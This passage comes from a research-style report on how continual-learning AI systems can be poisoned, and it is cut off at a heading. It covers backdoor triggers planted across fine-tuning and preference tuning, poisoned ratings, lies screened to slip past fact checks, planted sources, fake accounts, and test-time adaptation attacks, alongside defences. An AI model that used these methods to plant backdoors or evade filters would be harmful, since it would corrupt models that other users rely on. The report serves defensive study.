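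*LLM Hypnosis* claims in its abstract that a single user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes". The insecure code result is good evidence that such a user could affect answers to everyone, provided the company accepts 200 ratings from that user. The evidence for persistence is weaker, because the experiments did not test whether the changes lasted through further rounds of honest feedback.

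Users of code assistants may have more control. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *FDI* that some assistants also learn from users' corrections to suggested code, so an attacker can write part of the training example. The researchers built a code-completion system that trained continually on such feedback, and used a small number of crafted examples to plant a backdoor that made it produce vulnerable code or advertisements. An attacker could also test examples against the provider's filters first. The existing defences that the researchers examined were ineffective.

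### Why DPO can still be vulnerable

DPO may still be unsafe despite the weak DPO result in *LLM Hypnosis*. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who adds a trigger to some prompts and swaps the preferred and rejected answers. They used 42,537 preference pairs and asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of the tuned model's answers from 1 to 5.

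When the attacker poisoned the pairs with the most influence on training, poisoning 0.5% of the data led to a harmfulness score of 3.42. Poisoning the same share of randomly chosen pairs led to a score of only 2.26, and random poisoning had to cover 4% of the data to reach 3.43. Earlier attacks on PPO had also needed about 4%. A lower $\beta$ made the model more vulnerable, as would be expected from the loss formula.

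To find the influential pairs, the attacker needs a copy of the model that has already learned from the clean data. The best pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for two other models, so an attacker can't reliably find them using a different model. The results for randomly chosen pairs are therefore a better guide to what a chat user could do. Attacks without a trigger were much harder, and even the influential pairs had to make up 25% of the data to have the same effect as 50% chosen at random.

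### Poison spread over several training stages

A provider may train its assistant on example answers one month and on ratings the next. If it tests for poisoning separately at each stage, it can miss an attack that uses both.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. The attacker adds a trigger phrase to some of the harmful requests and replaces the refusals of those requests with harmful answers. In the next stage, preference tuning, the attacker swaps the preferred and rejected answers to prompts that contain the same phrase.

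The table shows how often the 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with harmful requests containing the trigger after both stages.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned (DPO) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data as equivalent to poisoning 1.5% of the preference data, but these are shares of different datasets. There were 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22. The preference data came from the same collection that Pathmanathan and colleagues used. The combined attack was more successful than the attack on preferences alone, and if the preference dataset was also the same size, it used fewer poisoned items, about 450 compared with 640.

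Before preference tuning, poisoning 2% of the refusals was enough to push the attack success rate above 90%. Clean DPO then reduced that rate to almost zero, so the model looked safe, but the combined results suggest that traces of the backdoor remained and made it easier to revive. With PPO, poisoning only the refusals or only the preferences had almost no effect, while poisoning both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest.

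Clean training between poisoned stages can help. A clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO suppressed the backdoor so well that PPO could not restore it. Attackers using different triggers also gained little from each other. The main danger is therefore one attacker, or a coordinated group, using the same trigger at several stages.

These experiments had at most three stages, so they don't show what happens over hundreds of nightly updates. But they give the provider a reason to count suspicious examples over the model's whole history, since 22 bad examples that had no visible effect in March could still help an attack succeed in June.

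### Learning from the next message

Users who never rate an answer may still reply that it was wrong or too long. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use these replies as training data without first converting them into ratings.

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model writes a full sentence, and the user complains. The same model then calculates the probability of each token in its answer twice, once from the original conversation and once with the complaint added to the prompt. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary token from 0.2 to 0.05, the training signal is $\log(0.05/0.2)$, or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely in similar conversations. If the probability does not change, the signal is zero.

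Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 real conversations selected because the users' replies contained feedback. Its score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following precise instructions and from 49.3 to 51.9 on a general comparison of chatbot answers. When they trained it on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were smaller and its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

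Irrelevant replies have little effect on the method. If a user asks for an email and then asks an arithmetic question, the second message contains almost no information about the email, so the probabilities barely change. In the examples the researchers examined, unrelated replies produced signals close to zero, although a few were slightly positive.

However, an attacker can write a false correction that directly addresses the answer, and the signal will be strong if the model tends to accept such corrections. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest adding principles to the prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback, but have not tested this defence.

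The method also learns quickly. In a test with simulated users, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour. Fast adaptation is useful for correcting mistakes, but a hostile user might be able to steer the model just as quickly. Most of the harm stays with that user if each user has a separate adapter, but other users are affected too if everyone shares the updated weights.

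### Judging users as well as messages

The provider could avoid ratings from hostile users by having another model judge the answers, but it would lose information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), answers revised with user feedback resolved more of the users' problems, yet a judge model tended to prefer answers written without that feedback.

The alternative is to keep users' feedback and work out whom to trust. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a classifier that learns to recognise unsafe messages. They call honest users helpers and hostile ones trolls.

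Checking a user's whole record helps a provider filter out hostile labels, because people who give one tend to give more. Suppose a model labels 85% of messages correctly, helpers always give the right label, and trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time. The model's labels will differ from 15% of helpers' labels and 71% of trolls' labels. If the provider removes every label that differs from the model's, it loses 15% of the helpers' correct labels and keeps 29% of the trolls' labels. If it instead removes users when at least five of their ten labels differ from the model's, it removes about 96% of trolls and only 1% of helpers.

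The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. If the model often misjudges a particular dialect, many of its mistakes will affect the same honest users.

In Ju and colleagues' experiments, half the users were trolls and each user supplied about ten messages. The researchers compared each label with the prediction of a model that had not been trained on it. They then removed messages whose labels didn't match the prediction, users with too many mismatches, or both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean data and, for comparison, the error rate with an ideal filter that is given the trolls' identities.

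| Method | Trolls who usually reverse labels | Careless users | Trolls who call difficult unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove messages | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove users | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove users and messages | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Ideal filter | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing users entirely did worse than removing individual messages, because even the trolls gave some correct labels. Combining the two methods worked best against ordinary trolls, with an error rate only four percentage points above the ideal filter's. When all the users were helpers, the combined method raised the error from 4% to 5%, a small drawback if trolls are common.

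The last type of troll, which the paper calls a gaslight troll, submits only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and labels them all safe. Against these trolls, no method improved on ordinary training, and most increased the error. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the checking model had no good evidence that the labels were wrong.

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Considering a user's other messages again made bad ones easier to identify. However, the main experiments used only about 200 training messages, and the researchers did not study repeated updates, in which a filter trained on bad data might begin to reject honest users.

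Later work gives reasons to be careful about removing raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that preference data has no agreed correct answers to check raters against, and that raters genuinely differ. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing raters who gave inconsistent answers changed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the removed ratings may have been noise, but a filter with such a large effect can also change whose values the model learns.

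Using a language model to decide whom to trust gives attackers another target. *LLM4Trust* (2026) tested models that predict trust between users in two Bitcoin trading networks. False ratings and misleading examples in the prompt made the predictions worse. Filtering and correcting the input improved performance under all the attacks tested, and recovered over 13% on average for attacks that exploited the timing of ratings.

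### Agreement across independent users

The provider could also require several users to approve an answer before the model learns from it. If 5% of accounts are hostile and the provider picks three raters at random, the chance that all three are hostile is $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. But if users choose what to rate, an attacker needs only three accounts to get an answer approved.

The provider therefore has to choose the raters itself. It can't show them another user's private conversation, but it could ask the model a similar question without personal details and send the new answer to randomly chosen volunteers. The new question would also leave out the attacker's instruction to choose between two statements. If the new answer doesn't contain the false claim, the original rating was poor evidence that users wanted that claim.

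*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may make similar mistakes, which reduces the effective sample size. By a standard formula, $n$ raters with an average correlation of $\rho$ provide about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent raters. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about nine independent raters.

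Relying on agreement among users also works against a user who knows more than the others. If a pharmacist corrects a common mistake about a medicine, three users who share the mistake may outvote the pharmacist.

### Caps and fake accounts

With a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit the 100 poisoned examples in the false-news experiment, and 1,000 accounts to submit the 5,000 that changed 16% of open answers. The cap has to apply over a long period, or a patient attacker can get around it.

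Caps apply to each account, and one person can get around them by opening many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Sun and colleagues assume that someone attacking a code assistant will use bot accounts and automate the feedback with scripts. The protection from caps therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts. An attacker may need only a few minutes to open 20 free accounts, while 20 accounts at $20 each would cost $400. Requiring payment or proof of identity makes the attack harder, but also excludes honest users who can't or won't provide it.

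A tight cap also makes it harder to judge users. In the earlier example, ten labels per user were enough to identify 96% of trolls. With five labels and a threshold of three disagreements, the provider would catch only 85% of trolls and remove nearly 3% of helpers. An attacker can also hide bad ratings among good ones. If each account gives 20 honest ratings and five false ones, the model will disagree with about 29% of the account's ratings, well below a threshold of one half. The provider should therefore judge an account by its full history, even when training on only a few of its ratings.

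*SAFER* (2025) cites earlier attacks that got past conventional defences by reversing only 0.3% of preference labels. Some defences need an upper limit on the number of bad ratings but do not have to identify them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the $K$ pairs that would change DPO training most if someone had reversed them, where $K$ is the largest number of reversals the provider expects. For a provider that expects at most 40 hostile accounts with five ratings each, $K$ is 200.

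How influential a pair is depends on how much its two answers differ, not on which one the user preferred, so an attacker can't hide a pair by reversing its rating. A milder version of the method gives the most influential pairs less weight instead of removing them. Yang and colleagues prove limits on the remaining damage for a simplified class of models with fixed features. The method discards useful data if there is no attack, and it helps most when the attacker has targeted the most influential pairs. The proof covers attackers who reverse existing ratings, but the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* also chooses the prompts. The guarantee also doesn't apply if fake accounts lead the provider to underestimate $K$.

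The provider can also cap how much feedback it accepts on one subject before a person checks it, which makes fake accounts less useful. A hundred approvals of statements about an unknown animal would then trigger a review whether they came from one account or from 20. However, the assistant would learn more slowly about a subject that has suddenly become popular for good reason, and an attacker could flood a subject with ratings just to cause that delay.

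## Deciding which factual claims to learn

Users of the webmail assistant also tell it facts. Suppose one user writes that the attachment limit is now 50 MB, but the model learned in its original training that it is 25 MB. The user may be reporting a real change, making a mistake or lying, and the message looks the same in each case. The provider has to decide whether to train on the claim.

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested four checks that could inform this decision.

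### Four checks on a claim

Surprise measures whether a claim is new to the model. For a prompt $x$, such as "The attachment limit is", and a claimed answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, it is the average of

$$s(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

under the current model. If the model gives "50 MB" a probability of 0.001, and the answer counts as one token, the surprise is 6.9. The system skips claims with a surprise of 1 or less, because the model already predicts them.

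Developers already use surprise to choose training data. *SuRe* fills its replay buffer with the most surprising examples and reached 72.1% accuracy on a long sequence of text tasks, compared with 69.1% for ordinary replay. Those tasks contained no deliberately false examples, so the results do not show how well this method works when some of the data is false.

The conflict check compares the claim with the answer $\hat{y}$ that the original model would have given before it learned anything from users. Writing $s_0$ for surprise under the original model, the gap is

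$$g(y) = s_0(y) - s_0(\hat{y})$$

and the system holds back any claim with a gap of 6 or more. If the original model gives "25 MB" a probability of 0.9 and "50 MB" 0.001, the gap is 6.8 and the system holds the claim back. If the claim is about the home town of an unfamiliar accounting firm, the model has only weak guesses. With a probability of 0.1 for its best guess and 0.005 for the claimed town, the gap is 3.0 and the claim passes. Metales and Grabenheinrich first measured the gap with the current model, but this held back 46% of true claims, because the adapter had become overconfident in patterns it had just learned.

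The verifier, here another language model, answers whether the claim is true. If a trusted source covers the subject, the verifier's input also includes a sentence from that source.

After training a candidate adapter on a group of claims, the system runs the regression test, which measures how strongly the model still prefers the true answer to a false one on up to 200 unrelated facts it had already learned. If the preference has weakened too much, the system restores the previous adapter.

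### A stream in which 30% of the claims are lies

The researchers needed true claims that no model could already know, so they invented 120 people and gave each a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport. They put 400 of these 600 facts in the stream as true claims and made lies from the other 200 by replacing the invented value with a wrong one. The remaining lies contradicted real facts that the model knew and came from CounterFact, a collection of real facts paired with false alternatives.

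At a poison rate of 30%, the stream held 171 lies, split almost evenly between the two kinds. Each claim appeared twice, in random order. The model processed the stream in groups of 16, and training changed only an adapter. Most tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the main comparisons also covered Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have about 3 billion each.

A lie about a known fact counted as absorbed if the trained model ranked it above the true answer. A lie about an invented person counted as absorbed if the model ranked it first among the 12 to 18 possible values.

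With surprise as the only check, the model learned 80% of the new facts at this poison rate. It also learned 99–100% of the false claims about known facts at every poison rate tested, and 68–86% of the false claims about invented people. False claims about known facts pass the check because a model that has learned a fact gives a low probability to any claim that contradicts it, which makes the claim surprising.

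In a further test, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of claims from each group, chosen at random. This stream also contained 100 true updates to known facts, which lowered the share of lies to about 25%, both in the stream and in the claims each model trained on. The model that used surprise absorbed 99.5% of the lies about known facts, and the model trained on random claims absorbed 88.9%. Surprise did somewhat worse because a lie about a known fact is always surprising enough to select, while random selection sometimes leaves one out. Even so, random selection does not protect a model from these lies.

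These percentages apply to questions in the same wording as the training claim. When the researchers rephrased the questions, the models gave the false answer for only 3–37% of the lies about known facts, depending on the system. An attacker could probably raise that figure by submitting each lie in many wordings. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues found in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026) that models trained on one repeated sentence can often state a fact without being able to use it, and that training on 24 varied examples largely removes this weakness.

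### Why tests of old knowledge do not filter lies

Metales and Grabenheinrich built the regression test as their main safety check. Even training on true claims moves the scores on old facts up and down, so they based the alarm threshold on the variation they had seen in clean training. They then combined the test with a simulated verifier that was right 60–90% of the time. The table shows the results at 30% poison.

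| Verifier accuracy | Groups undone per run | Lies among learned claims, without test | Lies among learned claims, with test | New facts learned, without test | New facts learned, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26.3 | 22.2% | 22.0% | 60% | 46% |
| 70% | 38.3 | 15.3% | 14.7% | 67% | 40% |
| 80% | 15.3 | 9.8% | 10.2% | 71% | 63% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 80% | 79% |

The test made the model learn less but left the share of lies almost unchanged. A lie about the attachment limit barely affects the model's answers about geography or chemistry, so scores on unrelated facts reveal little about which groups contain lies. Undoing a group also discards its true claims. For example, without the test, the model might learn 200 claims, 30 of them lies. If the test undoes half the groups roughly at random, the model learns about 100 claims, including about 15 lies, so the share of lies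 stays at about 15%.

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. Updates that contradicted a model's stored facts damaged even unrelated knowledge, while entirely new facts largely did not. Metales and Grabenheinrich saw some of this damage build up over a stream of updates. Systems that learned most of the 100 true updates retained 91–93% of the old facts that no update targeted, compared with 97% for a system that blocked most of the updates. But true updates caused this damage too, so a more sensitive test would still detect contradiction rather than falsehood.

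A test with questions closer to each claim might detect more, though the researchers did not try one. But it would face a similar difficulty, because learning "50 MB" changes answers about attachments whether or not the claim is true.

### What the conflict check can tell apart

Researchers often summarise a check like this with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the lies it catches against the true claims it wrongly holds back. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen true claim. Suppose three lies have gaps of 9, 7 and 4, and two true claims have gaps of 5 and 3. The lie has the larger gap in five of the six pairs of a lie and a true claim, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect check would score 1, and a coin toss would score 0.5.

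On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the conflict check scored 0.83 at separating lies about known facts from true new facts, but only 0.53 at separating those lies from true updates of the same kind of fact. It also scored only 0.49 at separating lies about invented people from true new facts. The table shows the share of each kind of claim that the check held back, as a range across the three models.

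| Claim | Held back |
|---|---|
| True, about a fact the model knows | 17–20% |
| True, about an invented person | 27–33% |
| False, about an invented person | 29–34% |
| False, about a fact the model knows | 71–81% |
| True update of a fact the model knows | 67–84% |

The check treats the last two kinds alike because both contradict the original model. A simpler measure, the original model's confidence in its own answer, scored between 0.80 and 0.88 at separating lies from new facts, even though it doesn't use the claim. So the conflict check mostly detects that a claim is about a subject the model already knows.

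A provider should also expect most of the claims it holds back to be true. With equal numbers of lies and true new facts, 74% of the held-back claims were lies. But if only ten of 1,000 claims are lies, the check would hold back about eight lies and 267 true claims at the same rates, before counting any updates. A provider can use the check to choose which claims to examine more closely, but not to justify rejecting them.

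An attacker with a copy of the original model can calculate the gap in advance and submit only lies with a gap below 6. About 23% of the lies about known facts qualify. Each of these had an 11.5% chance of passing both the conflict check and phi4, a 14-billion-parameter verifier, compared with 2.6% for unscreened lies.

Asking the model to reason about a claim may not help much either. In *Autolearn*, Choi (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 20 passages about real discoveries made after its training data ended and 20 plausible falsehoods. The model's average surprise at the two sets differed by only 0.12 standard deviations. The model then wrote questions about each passage and checked the answers against its existing knowledge. It fully approved 70% of the true passages and 68% of the false ones.

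### Verifiers that reject true claims

With the simulated verifier, the share of lies that the model absorbed closely followed the share that the verifier approved. The model is therefore about as trustworthy as the verifier, which can fail by accepting lies or by rejecting true claims. Metales and Grabenheinrich use "safety" for how few lies it accepts and "coverage" for how many true claims it accepts. A verifier that rejects everything has perfect safety but is useless because it has no coverage.

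The real verifiers were safe but had poor coverage. The table shows how many claims of each kind phi4 and the weaker, 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 accepted.

| Claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| True new fact with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact without a source | 0% | 0% |
| True update with a source | 30% | 40% |
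| True update without a source | 4% | 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from Google, behaved similarly in a test without updates. It approved about two of 170 lies per run but also rejected roughly 198 of 390 true claims, and the rejected claims were almost exactly those without a source. The model it supervised learned 51% of the new facts, compared with 86% under a perfect verifier.

Rejecting a claim about an unknown person is reasonable when there is no evidence, but refusing sourced updates is a fault, because the verifiers were told in the prompt that the source was correct. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in *Judging Against the Reference*, where they asked 13 models to mark answers against a supplied reference and replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the level of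 guessing. Firmer instructions reduced the drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2.

GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in these tests, so the results for phi4 and Llama 3.2 may not predict how stronger verifiers perform. Lee and colleagues also found that models followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly, which would include many of the updates a provider wants its model to learn. But a verifier that reliably follows its source will also approve false claims in a source written by an attacker.

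Sources can also disagree. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), verifiers often gave one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence. Most verifiers had usually listed some of the opposing evidence in these cases, but two open-weight models had done so for only 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 such verdicts. A provider could therefore have its software send any claim with listed counterevidence to a person, whatever the verdict.

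### Trusted sources and planted ones

Because both the conflict check and the real verifiers block true updates, Metales and Grabenheinrich also let the system learn a claim that the conflict check holds back, without using the verifier, if a trusted source gives the same value. The table shows the effect with a simulated verifier that is right 90% of the time and trusted sources for half the claims. The last column is the number of lies per 1,000 claims used in training.

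| System | True updates learned | New facts learned | Lies about known facts absorbed | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Verifier and conflict check | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Both, with the source route | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |

The full system learned the smallest share of lies, but it also learned fewer true updates than the verifier alone. With sources for every claim, it learned 98% of the updates, and lies fell to 18 per 1,000 learned claims. The improvement was greater with real verifiers, which reject most updates. With Phi4, the model learned 19% of the updates using the verifier alone and 47% using the full system, while lies fell from 23 to 9 per 1,000 learned claims. With Llama 3.2, the share of updates learned rose from 23% to 46%, and lies fell from 21 to 5 per 1,000.

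No lie could enter through the source route in these runs, because the researchers gave no lie a matching source. They then tested an attacker who planted sources for some of the lies about known facts. When the attacker did this for 10% of them, lies rose from 23 to 35 per 1,000 learned claims. At 30%, lies rose to 65, more than the 41 with the verifier alone in the same runs. If the rise between those two points is linear, the source route does more harm than good once the attacker can plant sources for about 14% of these lies.

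Honest sources can also be out of date. When 30% of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, the model learned no additional lies, but the share of updates it learned fell from 63% to 48%.

The provider's own help page is a good source for the attachment limit because users can't edit it. An attacker could edit a public wiki and then submit the matching claim, so a wiki is a poor source. An independent record of who can edit each source would help more here than a better verifier.

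The conflict check also reduced calls to the verifier by 43%, from about 661 to 374 per run. Even with the source route, about 180 claims per run still needed review, and the researchers did not measure the resources this would take.

The experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters and short claims about single facts. Only one attacker adapted, by screening lies in advance, and nobody tried to write lies that would fool the verifier. The low acceptance rates for phi4 and Llama 3.2 could therefore be too optimistic, since a real attacker would search for claims these models get wrong.

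### False facts in continued pretraining

A provider might also update its model by continuing the original training on newly collected text, without checking individual claims. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested how repeated falsehoods in such text affect the factual knowledge a model already has.

The study paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France. Each version appeared in many forms, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained on these texts alone, with the false versions making up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the training text.

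| Share of false texts | False answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract says that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" leads to false answers in over 55% of cases, but in its results the rate is that high only at 90% poisoning and above. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly the same or fell slightly, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. The changes often came suddenly after a long stable period. When all the texts were false, the shift was visible after about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 training steps.

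Making 10% of the texts false did far less damage here than the 30% poison rate did in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*. One likely reason is that nine true texts competed with every false one, whereas nothing in the other stream contradicted the lies about known facts. As with targeted errors in the spam filter, the damage may depend on the share of false examples among similar ones. The comparison is loose because the two studies trained and tested their models differently. Churina and colleagues also changed the number of false texts along with their share, so their results don't show how much each one mattered.

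Average scores on TruthfulQA, a general test whose questions invite common misconceptions, stayed within about 1.3 percentage points of the original models' scores. A provider that relied on this test would have missed the false answers about Paris, just as the regression test missed lies about single facts.

Churina and colleagues also report that poisoning severely damaged everyday reasoning, measured by the HellaSwag test, but their own control results make this doubtful. The poisoned 3-billion-parameter models lost an average of 12 to 16 points, while a model of the same size trained on clean text lost 15 to 17 by the later stages. The poisoned 7-billion-parameter models lost more, 21 to 27 points, but there was no clean control of that size.

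Some of the original knowledge survived the poisoning. When the researchers copied the internal state of a clean model into one of the poisoned model's later layers, the poisoned model preferred the correct answer again in up to 56.8% of cases. O'Neill and colleagues found that newly learned facts can also leave traces. Even when later training made models fail every question about some of these facts, the models kept a median of 69% of the increase in probability that the original training had given those statements. A false claim may therefore remain partly in a model's weights after it stops appearing in the model's answers.

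Like Metales and Grabenheinrich, Churina and colleagues tested only small models. Their training text also contained only statements of the chosen facts, whereas a real update would spread them through much other material. Their percentages show that repeated falsehoods can displace known facts but do not establish a safe limit for real training data.

### Keeping facts outside the weights

The provider could instead store accepted claims in a database and add the relevant ones to the prompt when a user asks a question, which makes the model less likely to lose them. O'Neill and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 20 invented facts, one after another. It then correctly answered 46% of questions about the first 19 facts if it had trained on varied examples of each fact, but only 1% if it had trained on repeated statements of each fact. The original model reached 91% when the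 prompt included the fact, but the marking was more lenient.

How well the model remembered an early fact depended mainly on how the researchers trained it on later ones. Changing the later training from repeated statements to varied examples raised accuracy on the early fact by 38 percentage points, while changing how the model had learned the early fact made no clear difference. One user's repetitive claims could therefore make the assistant forget what it had learned from another user.

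The provider can also find and delete a false entry in a database, as with an agent's saved notes. Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore recommend a database for facts that change often or may need removing. They recommend training only for stable facts that the model uses constantly, or where a database is unavailable. They did not test a database on the same stream, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

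The provider still has to decide which claims to accept. If it stores "50 MB" without checking, the assistant will give users the wrong limit, just as it would after training on the claim. False entries in an agent's memory can mislead it in the same way. But the database makes it practical to wait before accepting a claim. The provider can record who made the claim and when, keep it out of other users' answers, and look for confirmation.

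Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest training on an unsourced claim only after enough independent confirmations. They borrow the standard from hadith scholarship, which accepts certain reports about Muhammad because so many separate chains of people passed them on that collusion is implausible. They have not tested this rule. Shared mistakes and fake accounts would be problems for it, as they are for agreement among raters.

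## Protecting agent memory and models that adapt during use

A provider that trains overnight can check ratings and factual claims before the model learns from them. Two other kinds of continual learner have no separate training stage for these checks. One adjusts its weights on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. The other keeps its weights fixed but saves notes, rules or skills to read in later sessions.

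### How one user's inputs affect another user's results

Suppose the webmail provider uses an image classifier to recognise advertisements in attached pictures. Users start to send photographs darker than the training images, so the provider uses test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model to each new batch of unlabelled pictures.

Many of these methods change the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature $z$ using its average $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ in the current batch:

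$$z' = \frac{z-\mu}{s}$$

Suppose one feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 among clean pictures. The layer turns a value of 3.5 into 1.5, which is clearly above average. If an attacker supplies a tenth of the batch, all with a value of 12, the average rises to 3 and the standard deviation to about 3.1. The layer then turns the same 3.5 into only 0.16, and later layers can hardly distinguish that picture from an average one.

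The damage can also outlast the batch. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, attacked four methods, including these three:

- DUA keeps a running average of the normalisation values, much like the sender's complaint score, with steps that shrink over time.
- TENT changes some weights to make the model's predictions more confident, which can reinforce a wrong prediction as well as a right one.
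- TTT rotates each picture and trains the network to recognise the angle, which also changes the layers that the main task uses.

In an attack tested by Cong and colleagues, the attacker saw neither the weights nor the outputs of a test-time training (TTT) model. The attacker trained a substitute model on data similar to the original training data and designed images to mislead the substitute. Ten of these images reduced the TTT model's accuracy from 76% to 42%. When poisoned images made up a tenth of the input stream, accuracy fell by only about six points. Cong and colleagues tried four defences, including training on adversarial images and reducing the number of colour levels, and found none of them effective.

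### A more realistic attacker

The danger may be smaller than these early results suggest. Cong and colleagues' attacker could submit all his pictures before the model began adapting to other users' inputs. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) notes that another 2023 attack, DIA, needed only a small fraction of malicious examples in each batch. However, DIA's attacker could read the model's current weights and other users' inputs.

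*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter protocol. The attacker knows the model's design and starting weights, which are often public, but not its current weights. He sees only his own inputs and the model's answers to them. Every query counts towards his budget, and his inputs make up only part of the stream. The measure of damage is the error rate on other users' unaltered pictures.

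Su and colleagues' own attack trains a copy of the model to match the answers the attacker receives. Poisoned pictures designed on this copy did about as much damage as pictures designed with the real model's weights. The attack also keeps the network's internal representations of poisoned pictures close to those of ordinary ones, because unusual pictures affected other users less. It did more damage than earlier attacks under the same rules, but the researchers still concluded that adaptation methods are more robust than previously believed.

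They identified four practices that help:

- With a confidence threshold, the model does not learn from pictures it is unsure about. This weakens attacks that create uncertainty, but the researchers also designed pictures that the model confidently puts in the wrong class.
- With data augmentation, the model also uses altered copies of each picture, so it relies less on any single version.
- With a moving average of the weights over many updates, one bad update has less effect.
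- With random restoration, the system returns some randomly chosen weights to their original values after each update. An attacker's changes fade over time, but so does useful adaptation.

### A later defence and its limits

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) extends the idea of altered copies. The system makes four copies of each picture, using operations such as blurring, and compares the network's internal descriptions of all five versions. It drops the version that agrees least with the others and averages the remaining predictions, weighted by how well they agree. The model then learns from the result. The table shows TENT's average accuracy, as a percentage, on four collections of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

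| Defence | No attack | Half the pictures attacked | All pictures attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 53 | 28 |
| JPEG compression | 85 | 80 | 76 |
| Equal average of all versions | 84 | 80 | 77 |
| Full method | 85 | 81 | 80 |

Ordinary JPEG compression produced most of the improvement, while the full method has to process five versions of every picture. The protection also collapsed when the attacker knew about the random alterations and designed pictures that would still work after them.

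These figures include the attacker's own pictures, so they do not show how much the attack would harm other users. A model that never adapted scored about 80% on clean pictures and 38% when all were attacked. Adaptation therefore gained about five points without an attack and lost about ten more under a full attack, but most of the damage would have happened without adaptation.

MedBN, an earlier defence, replaces the average in the normalisation layer with the median. In the example above, the median would rise only from 2 to about 2.1. But when Koziak and Guo attacked every picture, TENT with MedBN scored 25%, slightly worse than TENT alone. A median offers little protection when most of the batch comes from the attacker.

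In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied chat models that update on a user's messages during a session. They found that screening messages before the model learned from them flagged every attack stream. They tested a perplexity-based detector on one model, where it missed every successful attack.

Giving each user a separate copy of the model would confine the harm to the attacker's own results, as with adapters trained on user feedback. The provider would also have to keep users' pictures in separate batches, and each copy would have much less data to adapt to.

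### From a saved note to an action

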